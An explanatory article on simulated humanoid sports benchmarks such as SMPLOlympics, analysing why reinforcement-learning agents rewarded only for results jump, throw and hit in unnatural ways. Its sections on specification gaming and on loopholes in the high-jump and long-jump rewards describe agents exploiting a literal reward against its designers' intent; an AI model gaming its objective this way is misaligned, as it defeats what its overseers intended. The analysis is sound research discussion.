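# Simulated humanoid sports tasks and the unnatural techniques agents adopt

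## What are simulated humanoid sports tasks, and how are agents trained on them?

In a simulated humanoid sports task, a program called an agent learns to move a computer model of the human body well enough to clear a high-jump bar, throw a javelin or return a tennis ball. The agent isn't told how to do this. It makes repeated attempts, receives points as it goes, and shifts towards the movements that scored well. Researchers in computer animation and robotics use these tasks to compare learning methods and to produce lifelike movement for animated characters. Some also hope to find sporting techniques that nobody has tried.

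Agents that learn in this way often succeed, but their movements often look very strange. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *SMPLOlympics* that movement learned without human examples can be erratic, inefficient and unlike anything a person does. Their collection of simulated sports is the main testing ground for the subject. Knowing what the agent controls, what information it has and what earns it points helps explain the strange movements.

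### The simulator and the body

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how objects move under gravity, contact and other forces. It works in small time steps. At each step, it uses the position and velocity of every object, and the forces acting on it, to compute where everything will be a fraction of a second later.

SMPLOlympics runs on Isaac Gym, a simulator from Nvidia. The paper *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) uses "actor" for anything made of rigid bodies and the joints between them. A rigid body never changes shape. Each joint allows a set number of independent motions, called degrees of freedom. A fixed joint has none, a hinge has one, and a ball-and-socket joint has three.

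A simulated humanoid is a person-shaped body that an agent controls. The standard one in SMPLOlympics is built from capsules and blocks and has 24 joints, 23 of which the agent can drive. Each driven joint takes three numbers, so a command to the whole body is a list of 69 numbers. Javelin and basketball require a grip, so for those SMPLOlympics uses a body with fingers, which has 51 driven joints and takes a command of 153 numbers. The other sports are set up so that the humanoid doesn't need to grip anything. In tennis, for example, a racket replaces the right hand.

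The commands usually control forces only indirectly. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a humanoid for which each command gives a target position for every joint. A small controller at each joint then calculates the turning force, or torque, that will bring the limb there, much like a damped spring. The most torque a joint may apply is its torque limit, which in effect sets how strong the body is. This humanoid has no muscles or tendons, and a fall does not hurt it.

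A real humanoid learning to climb stairs by trial and error can damage itself and its surroundings and injure people nearby, as Makoviychuk and colleagues point out. Simulation avoids these risks and is much faster. The simulator Isaac Gym can run tens of thousands of independent copies of a scene at once on a single graphics processor. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), Nvidia's report on its successor, this approach cut training times for complex robot tasks from days to hours.

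### The training loop

Agents learn through reinforcement learning, in which they improve by trial and error against a numerical score. At each step, the agent receives the *state*, a list of numbers that describes the current situation, and responds with an *action*, here the command to the joints. The simulator then moves the world forward, and the agent receives the new state and a *reward*, a number that rates what has just happened. A neural network called the *policy* turns states into actions, and training adjusts that network.

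The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected total of all rewards in an attempt, with later ones counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is slightly below one. Luo and colleagues set it at 0.99 and let the policy act 30 times per second. A point that lies three seconds in the future is therefore worth about 0.4 of a point now. This matters in an event with a run-up, because the agent has to value the jump while it is still many strides away.

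Nearly all the agents in this field learn through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The algorithm collects a batch of experience, estimates which actions led to more reward than expected, and makes those actions somewhat more likely in similar states. It limits each change so that one lucky batch does not ruin a policy that mostly works. The policy also adds a little random variation to its commands so that the agent can discover new behavior.

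Two training methods affect what the agent practises. *Early termination* ends an attempt as soon as a set condition occurs, such as a fall. This stops a fallen runner from earning more reward and saves the computing time of simulating a body on the ground. A *curriculum* starts with an easy version of the task and makes it harder as the agent improves.

Each SMPLOlympics policy trains for one event on about a billion samples, which takes one to three days on a single consumer graphics card. If each sample is one decision, at 30 decisions per second, that is slightly more than a year of uninterrupted simulated activity.

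### One attempt at the high jump

In the high jump, for example, the bar is 20 metres ahead of the starting point and 6 metres to the left. An invisible goal point is two metres beyond the bar and one metre above the ground. The state contains the position, rotation and velocity of every joint, along with the positions of the bar and the goal point. The agent receives these positions as exact coordinates instead of camera images.

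At the start of training, the policy's commands are nearly random. The body topples, early termination ends the attempt, and the score is close to zero. But some of the copies lurch towards the goal point before they fall, and these score slightly higher, so PPO makes that lurch more likely. Over many rounds, the policy can progress from lurching to stepping and then to running.

During the run-up, the agent earns a position reward. At each decision, the simulator measures how many metres closer the body has moved to the goal point since the last decision and awards that number as points. A body running straight at the goal at 6 metres per second gains 20 centimetres between decisions, earning 0.2 points. Covering the whole distance earns about 23 points, whether the agent sprints, hops or cartwheels.

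A second term applies only from half a metre before the bar to half a metre past it. There the agent also receives the height of its body, in metres, at every decision. An agent crossing this strip at 5 metres per second would spend a fifth of a second there, or six decisions, and at a height of 2 metres it would collect about 12 extra points. A higher jump would earn more, with no upper limit. In the athletic event, by contrast, an athlete who clears the bar by half a metre gets no more credit than one who clears it by a centimetre.

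The attempt ends if the body touches the bar, fails to pass it, falls before the jump or leaves the run-up area. Luo and colleagues use a curriculum of four bar heights: 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres. If the bar started high, an unskilled agent would never get over it and so would never receive the rewards for doing so.

That is the whole *task reward*, the score for the sporting result. It has no terms for the take-off foot, the arms, or the direction the body faces as it crosses the bar. A *task-only agent* trains on the task reward without any recordings of people, so its only information about how humans jump is what the shape of the simulated body implies.

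Some events in the collection have more complex rewards than others. The hurdling reward has a single term, progress towards the finish line. The javelin reward comes in timed stages, first for holding the javelin steadily, then for throwing it, and then for making it fly far. A small term in the throwing stage also discourages the agent from moving its body about. Designers call this use of intermediate rewards reward shaping. It makes a hard task learnable, but it also puts some of the designer's ideas about method into a score that should measure the result.

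### SMPLOlympics and HumanoidOlympics

A team from Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia released SMPLOlympics in June 2024. It covers five individual sports (golf, javelin, high jump, long jump and hurdling) and six competitive ones (table tennis, tennis, fencing, boxing, soccer and basketball). One passage in the paper gives the total as ten, but the paper lists eleven. Several of the competitive sports also include smaller exercises that are easier to score, such as penalty kicks, free throws and returning balls from a launcher. For boxing and fencing, the team trains two agents against each other, holding one fixed while the other learns.

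The first four letters of the name refer to SMPL, a digital model of the human body. *SMPL*, by Loper, Mahmood and colleagues, describes how the model uses thousands of three-dimensional scans to capture how body shape varies between people and with pose. SMPL is a surface for graphics and has no motors, so Luo and colleagues built a physically simulated humanoid with the same arrangement of joints.

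They chose the SMPL body because so much motion capture already exists in its format, especially in a collection called AMASS. Motion capture is the recorded movement of real people, stored as joint positions and angles over time. Software that estimates a person's pose from ordinary video can also produce SMPL data. Most other simulated bodies require researchers to translate a recording from one skeleton to another first, and earlier sports projects each used their own skeleton. A tennis player's stroke can go from a broadcast to the SMPL body without that translation. It still needs a clean-up step, in which a simulated body imitates the estimated motion and so removes what is physically impossible.

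The benchmark compares four training set-ups, all of which use PPO as the learning algorithm. The first, also called PPO here, trains on the task reward alone. AMP (Adversarial Motion Priors) adds a style reward, weighted equally with the task reward, for movement that a trained classifier cannot tell from human recordings. PULSE uses only the task reward but replaces direct joint commands with a latent action space. This is a small set of control variables, learned from AMASS, that a decoder turns into human-like movement. The fourth set-up, PULSE with AMP, combines PULSE's control variables with AMP's style reward. The last three set-ups have a *motion prior*, which is anything learned from human motion data that biases an agent towards human movement.

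Each trained agent then goes through 1,000 trials. Depending on the sport, performance is measured by the success rate under the event's rules, the distance an athlete or a javelin travels, the number of balls returned, or how far a shot lands from its target. None of these metrics measures technique. Luo and colleagues judge whether a movement is human-like from pictures and video. This is probably good enough for a jump with flailing limbs, but it means that the evidence on style, unlike the evidence on success, is mostly not quantitative.

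A later version of the project, *HumanoidOlympics*, keeps the same sports and set-ups and adds models of two real Unitree humanoids, the full-size H1 and the smaller G1. These models use the joint limits, weights and torque limits from earlier projects that transferred skills from simulation to physical robots. The simulated H1 therefore has to jump using no more than roughly a real robot's strength, a restriction that the original humanoid does not have.

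Simulated humanoids were common before 2024, but the standard tests for them mostly involved locomotion, such as walking, running, standing up and crossing rough ground. Luo and colleagues note that OpenAI Gym and dm_control, two widely used collections of tasks, had only locomotion tasks for humanoids. Separate projects had covered tennis, boxing, soccer and other sports, but each used its own body, simulator and learning method, so nobody could compare the results. SMPLOlympics keeps the body design and training settings largely the same across sports.

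The most similar benchmark, *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024), appeared a few months earlier and likewise found that most humanoid benchmarks had concentrated on locomotion. It provides a simulated Unitree H1 robot with two dexterous hands and 27 tasks, 15 of which involve whole-body manipulation, such as unloading a truck or wiping a window. A few tasks are athletic, including running hurdles, catching and shooting a basketball, and swinging on a high bar, but the benchmark is intended for developing useful robots, and its baselines don't use human demonstrations. More recently, *MyoChallenge 2025* (2026) set table tennis and soccer tasks for bodies driven by simulated muscles.

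Sport has an advantage over a task like walking across rubble for studying technique, because the results are easy to measure and people have spent generations working out how to improve them. Almost any spectator can also tell when a hurdler is moving oddly.

### Result and technique

An odd technique is not necessarily wrong, but it can be a case of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block upside down.

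The high-jump reward has loopholes of this kind. Moving away from the goal point scores zero rather than a negative number, so an agent could in principle step back and be rewarded twice for covering the same ground. It could also linger in the strip in front of the bar, where it is rewarded for height each time it chooses an action. Either behavior would clearly be a fault, but Luo and colleagues report no agent that did either.

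A bizarre leap that clears the bar is harder to judge. It does what the designers wanted if they only wanted height. Even if they wanted a high jump that an athlete would recognise, they left most of that out of the reward, so it is not obvious that the agent has exploited anything. Luo and colleagues list the discovery of new sports techniques among the benefits they hope for, which would make little sense if every departure from human form were an error.

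When an agent earns points only for the result, many different movements can score highly in the same event. What determines which one training settles on?

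## What do agents do when only the result is rewarded?

Training tends to settle on the first movement that works and can be improved by small changes, whether or not an athlete would choose it. Researchers had seen this produce unnatural techniques in running, throwing and kicking years before SMPLOlympics.

### Early cases: running, throwing and kicking

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained simulated bodies to cross obstacle courses with hurdles, gaps and walls. The team, from the AI company DeepMind, wanted to know whether jumping, crouching and turning would emerge without a separate reward for each. At every step its humanoid earned

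r = min(v, 4) − 0.005(v² + s²) − 0.05y² − 0.02u² + 0.02

where v is forward speed in metres per second, s is sideways speed, y is the distance from the middle of the track, and u² is the sum of the squared joint commands, a measure of effort. The 4 is the team's usual cap on the speed that counts, and the final 0.02 is a bonus for not having fallen. A humanoid running straight ahead at 4 metres per second gains about 3.9 points per step before the deduction for effort, so nearly the whole score comes from speed.

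Humanoids learned to jump across gaps, get over hurdles and weave between walls. For every type of course, Heess and colleagues obtained several agents that scored well and looked good, but other agents moved in ways the researchers call "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". The researchers attribute this to the humanoid's many joints, which let it exploit whatever the task leaves unspecified, and to training that gets stuck on a mediocre solution.

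A year later, in *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) compared agents trained with and without human examples. In one task, a humanoid had to throw a ball at a target 2.5 to 3.5 metres away. In the other, it had to hit a nearby target with its foot. For each task, they trained one agent only on the task reward, one only on a reward for imitating a motion capture clip (a baseball pitch or a spinning kick), and one on both. They tested each agent in 100 trials.

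| Training reward | Throws that hit the target | Kicks that hit the target |
|---|---|---|
| Task and imitation | 75% | 99% |
| Imitation only | 5% | 19% |
| Task only | 93% | 55% |

The thrower trained only on the task reward ran towards the target with the ball rather than really throwing it. Until the ball comes within 20 centimetres of the target, which counts as a hit, the agent earns e^(−4d²) points per step, where d is the distance in metres between ball and target. That is practically zero at 3 metres, about 0.02 at 1 metre and 0.37 at half a metre. After a hit, the agent earns a full point per step. The reward depends only on where the ball is, so the agent can score well by carrying it most of the way.

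It was also more reliable, hitting 93% of targets against 75% for the agent that had learned a proper pitch. In the kicking task, the agent without an example did much worse, hitting only about half its targets. An odd technique can therefore earn more or less task reward than the human one. Most scores in *DeepMimic* come from a single training run, but Peng and colleagues report that behavior was consistent across repeated runs.

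### Why the reward leaves the technique open

In simulated athletics, many different movements can easily earn the same total reward, so the reward doesn't determine the technique. The hurdling agent in SMPLOlympics makes about 340 decisions in an 11-second race and sends the joints 69 numbers each time, more than 23,000 in all. Its reward depends only on how far the body's position moves towards the finish line at each decision, so the arms can move in any way that leaves this progress unchanged.

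PPO belongs to a family of algorithms that improve a policy by following the gradient

∇J = E[∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a)]

Here J is the expected total reward, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The advantage, A(s, a), is how much more reward follows that action than the policy usually gets from that state. Training makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than usual. Suppose a runner's left arm swings overhead at every stride, with no effect on speed. The advantage of the swing averages zero, so training does not, on average, make it less likely.

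An arm swing that was useless early in training can become part of a working technique and be hard to remove later. The agent learns to balance with its arm swinging overhead, so suddenly holding the arm still might make it fall.

An agent can also keep using a movement when a better one exists. For example, an agent that has learned to hop over hurdles with both feet together would have to go through many clumsy in-between movements to reach a hurdler's stride. PPO changes a policy in small steps, so if all of these movements score worse than hopping, the agent will probably keep hopping. Researchers call such a movement a local optimum.

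Heess and colleagues found signs of both explanations when they repeated the humanoid's training, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the network's starting weights. The humanoids developed very different behaviors. Some of these differences came with differences in final score, which suggests that certain runs had reached a local optimum. Where the scores did not differ, the agents seem to have found different but equally good solutions.

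The simpler bodies in the same study varied much less. A two-legged walker with six driven joints, confined to a vertical plane, learned the same skills reliably across seeds, and a four-legged body with eight driven joints varied only slightly. The humanoid had 21 driven joint motions, and the one in SMPLOlympics has 69. More joints allow more movements that score equally well, but the humanoid was also harder to balance, which could account for some of the variety.

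Heess and colleagues had hoped that varied surroundings would narrow the range of movements agents learn. A peculiar gait may work on a flat track and fail on rubble, so training on many kinds of ground should favour movements that work generally. Track and field offers little such variety, since the runway is flat and the bar is always in the same place. An agent therefore loses no reward by learning a movement that works only there.

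People also choose their movements partly to avoid things like fatigue, pain and injury. The reward formulas in SMPLOlympics include no penalty for effort. Adding one may not be enough, since Heess and colleagues penalized effort and still got strange gaits. Peng and colleagues observe that effort penalties in earlier work often brought only modest improvements.

### The scores in SMPLOlympics

The table below gives the results Luo and colleagues report for their task-only agents, along with the human records they chose for comparison. They list no human figures for the ball sports.

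| Event | Task-only result | Success rate | Human record | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High jump, 1 m bar | 4.08 m | 100% | 2.45 m | Unnatural jump |
| High jump, 1.5 m bar | 4.11 m | 100% | 2.45 m | Unnatural jump |
| Long jump | 19.42 m | 53.6% | 8.95 m | Unnatural jump |
| 110 m hurdles | 11.22 s | 57.6% | 12.8 s | Bounces over the hurdles, sometimes falls |
| Javelin | 44.5 m | 100% | 104.8 m | Inhuman throw |
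| Golf | No hits with the club | 0% | none given | Strikes the ball with the pelvis |
| Tennis | 2.76 hits, 1.92 m from target | none given | none given | Inhuman swing |
| Table tennis | 1.01 hits, 0.06 m from target | none given | none given | Inhuman swing |
| Free throw | 91.4% of shots scored | 91.4% | none given | No proper free-throw motion |

Luo and colleagues give one set of scores per event and don't report how scores varied across training runs. A second high jumper trained only on the task reward might have moved quite differently and scored the same.

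The reward formulas in the paper's appendix help explain the scores. The following account of the incentives they create is an interpretation, because Luo and colleagues did not vary the terms one by one to see which produced the strange movements.

### High jump

The high-jump agent earns points for progress and for its body height near the bar. The reward formula does not include the bar's height, which matters only because the attempt ends if the agent touches the bar or fails to pass it.

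When the bar was raised from 1 metre to 1.5 metres, the height the agent reached rose by only 3 centimetres. The agent gained points for every extra centimetre, whatever the bar's height, so it jumped about as high as it could both times. An agent trying to clear the bar by a safe margin would have had reason to jump much lower over the 1-metre bar.

The formula also favours a slow crossing, because the agent collects the height bonus each time it makes a decision near the bar. At a height of 4 metres, the bonus totals about 24 points for a body crossing at 5 metres per second and 60 points at 2 metres per second. A steep leap that crosses the bar slowly therefore earns far more than a fast, flat one that reaches the same height. In their text, Luo and colleagues describe the jump only as unnatural and inhuman, so it isn't clear how far their agent took advantage of this.

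The agent's 4.08 metres is not directly comparable to the record of 2.45 metres, which is the height of a bar that an athlete cleared. The agent's bar was at 1 metre, so 4.08 metres must be the height of some part of its body, but Luo and colleagues do not define the measure. The reward uses a single body position, probably the pelvis. If the pelvis reached 4.08 metres, the agent would clear a bar at the record height even with its legs hanging straight down. If the figure refers to the top of the head, the feet of an upright adult-sized body would be at about 2.3 metres, just too low to clear that bar.

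On either reading, the body rises more than two metres, which no person could do. Such a leap depends on how strong the simulated joints are, which the reward does not affect.

### Long jump

The long-jump runway is 20 metres long. At each decision before the jump line, the agent earns

progress + 0.01 × forward speed

and past the line it earns

progress + 0.01 × forward speed + 0.1 × body height + 30 × distance past the line

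Progress means the same as in the high jump, here towards a goal point 10 metres beyond the line.

The last term outweighs the others. The whole run-up earns about 26 points before discounting, 20 for progress and 6 for speed. The speed bonus totals 6 points at any pace because a faster runner makes fewer decisions on the way. A single decision with the body one metre past the line earns 30 points, and one at eight metres earns 240.

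The formula does not depend on whether the feet are off the ground. A body that runs to a point eight metres past the line earns the same 240 points there as one that jumps to it. An agent that lands on its feet can also keep collecting points where it stands, at 30 decisions a second, because the only listed conditions for ending an attempt are falling and leaving the track.

The rules of the event require the feet to be behind the line before the jump, but the reward does not penalize overstepping. Overstepping or falls could explain why the task-only agent succeeded in only 53.6% of its trials, but Luo and colleagues do not say which was more common.

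The 19.42 metres may include steps taken after the jump. The paper defines average distance as how far an agent or object travels, without saying where the measurement starts or ends. It must start at or near the line, because the PULSE agent succeeded every time with an average of 5.1 metres, which would have left it far short of the line if measured from the start of the runway. But the measurement may continue after the landing until the attempt ends.

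The agent could conceivably cover 19.42 metres in a single flight. To lift its pelvis to about 4.1 metres in the high jump, it would need an upward speed of nearly 8 metres per second at take-off. That speed would keep it in the air for about 1.6 seconds, so it would have to move forward at about 12 metres per second to cover 19.42 metres. This is around the top speed of the fastest human sprinters and well above the 9.8 metres per second that the hurdling agent averaged. Luo and colleagues write that the agent can jump great distances, so the result is probably a real leap, though perhaps not of exactly 19.42 metres.

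### Hurdles

The hurdling agent's only reward is one point for each metre of progress. The ten hurdles are 1.067 metres high, but in training their heights vary randomly between 0 and 1.167 metres. The task-only agent learned to bounce over them energetically. Its time of 11.22 seconds would beat the human record by more than a second and a half, but it finished only 57.6% of its races.

The reward does not directly depend on finishing time, so every agent that finishes gets about 110 points. Speed matters only because the discount factor makes later points worth less. Discounted to the start of the race, a run at the agent's average speed of 9.8 metres per second is worth about 32 points, compared with about 28 at the human record pace of 8.6 metres per second.

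The agent loses little if it falls late. A fall 15 metres from the finish loses it at most 15 of the 110 points, while in athletics a hurdler who fell there would usually lose the race. The falls seem to have come late, since the average distance over all trials was 108.9 metres. If Luo and colleagues counted each finished race as 110 metres, the unfinished ones averaged about 107. If they let finishers run on, which seems likely because the PULSE agent averaged 122.1 metres, the unfinished races averaged roughly 91 metres, between the ninth and tenth hurdles.

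A bouncing technique that covers most of the track quickly can therefore score well even though it often ends in a crash. It would be useless to a coach, at least until the agent learned to stay on its feet.

### Javelin

The javelin is the only one of the four track and field events in which the task-only agent did worse than the human record. The agent's 44.5 metres is less than half the record that Luo and colleagues cite, 104.8 metres. Uwe Hohn set that record in 1984 with a javelin design that athletics authorities soon replaced, but the agent's distance is also less than half of 98.48 metres, the longest throw with the new design when SMPLOlympics appeared.

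The agent's reward changes with time:

| Time | Reward at each decision |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.6 s | 0.9 × grip + 0.1 × javelin steadiness |
| 0.6 to 1.2 s | 0.9 × throw + 0.05 × body steadiness − 0.05 × grip |
| After 1.2 s | 0.9 × throw + 0.1 × javelin steadiness |

Grip measures how close the right hand is to the javelin. Javelin steadiness measures how close the javelin is to a standard flying pose, pointing forward and tilted 30 degrees upwards. Body steadiness is highest when the body stays at its starting position. The throw term encourages a longer throw, but Luo and colleagues describe it only in words.

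The agent has too little time to throw like an athlete. Javelin throwers build up speed in a run-up that lasts several seconds, but this agent has 1.2 seconds for the whole throw. The attempt ends if the javelin gets too far from the right hand before then or stays too close to it afterwards, so the agent has to release it at about 1.2 seconds. The body-steadiness term also discourages a run-up, but only slightly, because it can add no more than 0.9 points over the whole throwing stage.

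Luo and colleagues call the throw an inhuman strategy. In this event, some of the difference from human form comes from the schedule the designers set, under which a champion's technique would also fail. The shortened throw may also explain some of the lost distance.

### Golf

In the golf event, a club 1.14 metres long replaces the humanoid's right hand, and the target is up to 20 metres away. The task-only agent never hit the ball with the club. *HumanoidOlympics* reports that it instead struck the ball with the block that forms its pelvis.

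At each decision the agent earns the sum of four terms, none of which can exceed 1:

r = ball progress + club contact + ball closeness + predicted landing

Three of these terms depend only on the ball: how far it has just moved towards the target, how close it is to the target, and how close to the target it should land at its current speed and direction. They are the same whichever part of the body set the ball moving.

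The club-contact term is the exception. It is worth 1 once the club has touched the ball, and before that it is e^(−100d²), where d is the distance between club and ball in metres. This value falls steeply with distance, from 0.37 at 10 centimetres to 0.02 at 20 centimetres and about 0.0001 at 30 centimetres. An agent that keeps the club further away than that gets practically no signal that moving it closer would help.

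The pelvis shot looks more like a local optimum than a clever exploit. The agent gives up the points for club contact, and because the attempt ends after two seconds if the club has not touched the ball, it also gives up any reward it could have earned later. A good shot with the club would have scored more. The same learning algorithm could also learn such a shot, since the AMP agent hit the ball with the club in every trial. The task-only agent apparently found a way to move the ball with its hips first, and improved on that.

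An attempt also ends if the ball comes too close to the body, which should have made the pelvis shot difficult. Luo and colleagues do not specify how close is too close or explain how the agent avoided triggering this rule.

### Tennis and table tennis

In both racket sports, the agent's reward depends on whether it has hit the ball yet. In tennis, it earns

- e^(−d²) before contact, where d is the distance from racket to ball
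- 1 + e^(−m²) after contact, where m is the distance from the ball's predicted landing point to the target

with both distances in metres. The attempt ends when the agent misses the ball or hits it out. These terms encourage the agent to get the racket to the ball and to place the shot, and they are silent on the stance, the swing and the follow-through.

On average, the task-only tennis player returned 2.76 balls per trial and landed its shots 1.92 metres from the target, the most accurate result of the four training set-ups. At that distance, though, the accuracy term is worth only about 0.03 points per decision, while the agent gets a full point for having made contact. Accuracy makes little difference to the score unless a shot lands within about a metre of the target.

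The table tennis reward has the same form, except that after contact the agent also earns a point per decision for every successful hit so far. Luo and colleagues included this term to encourage longer rallies, but the task-only agent averaged only 1.01 hits. It placed its shots within 6 centimetres of the target but often failed to return the second ball.

A better solution was available, because a second hit would have raised the agent's reward from about 3 points per decision to about 4. A plausible explanation is that the agent learned a first stroke that left its body badly placed for the next one. Any small change towards a more balanced stroke might then have reduced accuracy immediately and led to a second hit only much later in training. The published results do not show whether this happened. They do show that an agent rewarded only for the task can earn much less than is possible,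 so its strange movements are not necessarily efficient.

### Free throws

For the basketball free throw, the humanoid starts 4.5 metres from the hoop with the ball between its hands. At each decision it earns

0.5 × e^(−0.1w²) + 0.5 × velocity towards the hoop

and a one-time bonus if the ball goes in. Here w is the difference, in metres per second, between the ball's velocity and an ideal velocity that the simulator calculates from the positions of the ball and the hoop.

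This reward's formula specifies the ball's speed and direction at every moment, so the agent does not have to discover what kind of shot would reach the hoop. As printed, the equations give the ball no upward speed, presumably because of a sign error. With the sign corrected, they describe a ball that reaches the hoop at the top of its arc, whereas a basketball player's shot drops into the hoop from above. The reward does not specify how the body should produce the shot.

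The paper and its project page seem to conflict about the outcome. In the paper's results, the task-only agent scored on 91.4% of its shots, the highest rate of the four training set-ups. On the project page, however, Luo and colleagues write that the task-only and AMP agents both failed to learn a proper free-throw motion, and the AMP agent scored on none of its shots. They add in the paper that only the two PULSE set-ups solved golf, penalty kicks and free throws effectively and consistently.

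These statements can be reconciled if the project page is describing the form of the shot, not whether it went in, and the sentence in the paper means that only the PULSE agents solved all three tasks. That reading of the paper is true, since the task-only agent scored zero in golf and penalty kicks. But the page also describes the PULSE agents' success rate as high, which would be an odd contrast if the task-only agent had done slightly better. The 91.4% is the only measurement, so it deserves more weight than the descriptions. If it is correct, the free throw is the only ball sport here in which a task-only agent was both reliable and more successful than the agents with human data.

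### Fencing and boxing

Luo and colleagues judge fencing and boxing by eye and report no scores, so there is no measured task-only result in either sport. The formula is still informative. A fencer earns

0.1 × facing + 0.1 × approach + 0.6 × sword closeness + 1 × touch

The facing and approach terms reward the agent for turning and moving towards its opponent. The sword closeness term measures how near the tip of the sword is to the opponent's head or trunk, and the touch term gives a point whenever the tip hits either with enough force. Boxing uses the same terms, with the fist in place of the sword.

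The fencing reward has no penalty for being hit. In real fencing, a hit can lose the bout, so fencers spend much of their time parrying and keeping their distance. A simulated fencer loses points from a hit only if it falls over or steps off the playing area, either of which ends the attempt. Luo and colleagues write that training two agents against each other encourages both offensive and defensive strategies, but with this reward, an agent would learn to defend itself only if doing so helped it stay upright and keep attacking.

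## How much of the oddity comes from the simulated body and physics?

The strength of the simulated body probably explains how high and far task-only agents jump, but it explains much less of how strange they look. The PULSE agent has the same body, but it jumps in a recognisable style and at about the speed of a human high jumper. Agents with weaker or more realistic bodies can still move oddly or fail to learn the sport.

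### A body with the same strength everywhere

Luo and colleagues limited the torque at every joint of the SMPLOlympics humanoid to 500 newton-metres (Nm). Torque is force multiplied by distance from the joint, so each joint could just hold up a 51-kilogram weight at the end of a one-metre arm.

Human joints vary greatly in strength, because the muscles around the hip are far larger than those around the wrist. The humanoid's joints all have the same strength limit, so its neck is as strong as its hips. Its wrist could support half a tonne on the palm, 10 centimetres from the joint, and its elbow could hold about 170 kilograms in one hand. This makes new techniques possible. For example, throwing the arms upwards during take-off presses the feet harder into the ground and adds height. Athletes do this too, but their arms are much weaker than their legs.

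The humanoid can also use its full strength instantly and at any speed. *MyoChallenge 2025* points out that most humanoid robots rely on simplified motors that leave out the delay before a muscle produces force and the complex behavior of muscles and tendons. A human muscle gets weaker the faster it shortens, so a sprinter's leg can't push with full force while moving at full speed. A simple motor with a fixed torque limit has no such trade-off. If it applied 500 Nm while turning at 10 radians per second (about one and a half turns per second), that single joint would deliver 5,000 watts.

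Some of the humanoid's joints may also bend in ways that a person's cannot. A human knee is mostly a hinge, but each of the humanoid's driven joints, including the knees and elbows, takes three control inputs. How far a simulated knee can twist or bend sideways depends on its range limits, which Luo and colleagues do not list.

Finally, the humanoid never gets tired or hurt. It can use full torque on every stride of a hurdles race, and it loses no points for a hard landing after a jump. If the high jumper's pelvis really rises to 4 metres, it comes down at about 28 kilometres per hour, which would give an athlete good reason not to attempt the jump.

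### Take-off speed in the high jump

The heights in SMPLOlympics make it possible to estimate how far the agents exceed human ability. Once a jumper has left the ground, only gravity matters (air resistance is negligible at these speeds). To rise by a height h, the body needs an upward speed at take-off of

v = √(2gh)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose that the reported height is that of the pelvis, which starts at about 0.95 metres when the humanoid stands upright. The task-only agent reached 4.08 metres over the 1-metre bar, a rise of 3.13 metres, so

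v = √(2 × 9.81 × 3.13) ≈ 7.8 metres per second

The PULSE agent reached 2.01 metres over the same bar. Its rise of 1.06 metres requires about 4.6 metres per second.

Nicholson, Jongerius and colleagues (2022), in *The Association Between Hip-Shoulder Separation Angles and Technique Characteristics*, measured the best jumps of 29 finalists at the 2017 and 2018 World Championships. The 17 men took off at an average upward speed of 4.65 metres per second, with a standard deviation of only 0.20. The task-only agent's upward speed is about 1.7 times that. Because energy depends on the square of speed, the agent needs nearly three times as much energy per kilogram for the upward part of the jump.

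These estimates are slightly too high, because a jumper's body is already raised at take-off. The male finalists' centre of mass, the average position of all the body's mass, was at 1.33 metres when the foot left the ground. If the agents' pelvises also started from 1.33 metres, the task-only agent would need 7.3 metres per second and the PULSE agent 3.7. This probably overcorrects, since the men were 1.92 metres tall on average and the pelvis is not quite at the centre of mass. The true values should lie between these figures and the original estimates.

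| Jumper | Upward speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Task-only agent, 1 m bar | 7.3–7.8, calculated |
| Male world finalists | 4.65, measured |
| PULSE agent, 1 m bar | 3.7–4.6, calculated |
| Female world finalists | 3.96, measured |

If the 4.08 metres refers to the top of the head instead, an upright humanoid 1.75 metres tall would still need a vertical takeoff speed of about 6.8 metres per second. The task-only agent is much faster than a human under any plausible reading of the figure.

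The task-only agent and the finalists differ in take-off speed by about 3 metres per second, far more than elite jumpers differ from one another. *Differences in run-up, take-off, and flight characteristics* (Nicholson, Epro and colleagues, 2024) compared successful and failed attempts at the same bar height by seven men in the 2018 indoor final, which the earlier study also covered. The men took off at 4.62 metres per second when they cleared the bar and 4.46 when they didn't, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a group of seven.

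### Take-off speed in the long jump

The distance of a jump depends on the angle of take-off as well as the speed. If the body lands at the height from which it took off, the distance is

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

where θ is the angle above the ground. An angle of 45 degrees gives the greatest distance for a given speed, so the lowest speed that could carry the task-only agent 19.42 metres is

v = √(gR) = √(9.81 × 19.42) ≈ 13.8 metres per second

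Landing with the body half a metre lower would reduce the required take-off speed only to about 13.6 metres per second. The *Biomechanical report for the IAAF World Championships London 2017 long jump men's* gives speeds of 9.91 to 10.82 metres per second for the finalists' last few steps before take-off. The agent would therefore have to leave the ground at least 28% faster than the fastest finalist's run-up.

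A 45-degree take-off at 13.8 metres per second would need an upward speed of 9.8 metres per second, more than the agent seems to achieve in the high jump. At the high jumper's upward speed of 7.8 metres per second, the total speed would have to be about 14.5 metres per second. These figures assume that the agent covered the 19.42 metres in a single flight, with no steps after landing included.

Extra strength can also change which technique is best. An athlete who took off at 10 metres per second and 45 degrees would fly more than 10 metres, further than the world record of 8.95 metres. This would require an upward speed of about 7 metres per second, but *Kinematic determinants of take-off performance in elite and sub-elite male long jumpers* reports that the take-off foot is on the ground for only about 0.11 to 0.12 seconds. To gain that much speed in 0.12 seconds, the leg would have to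 push with an average force of seven times body weight. Athletes can't do this, so they take off at a much lower angle and rely on their running speed.

A stronger body can take off more steeply and go further. Its leap could be the right technique for that body, even if a coach might call it poor. So some of what looks strange in agents trained only on the task may be a sensible use of strength that people lack.

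### How much torque a human jump needs

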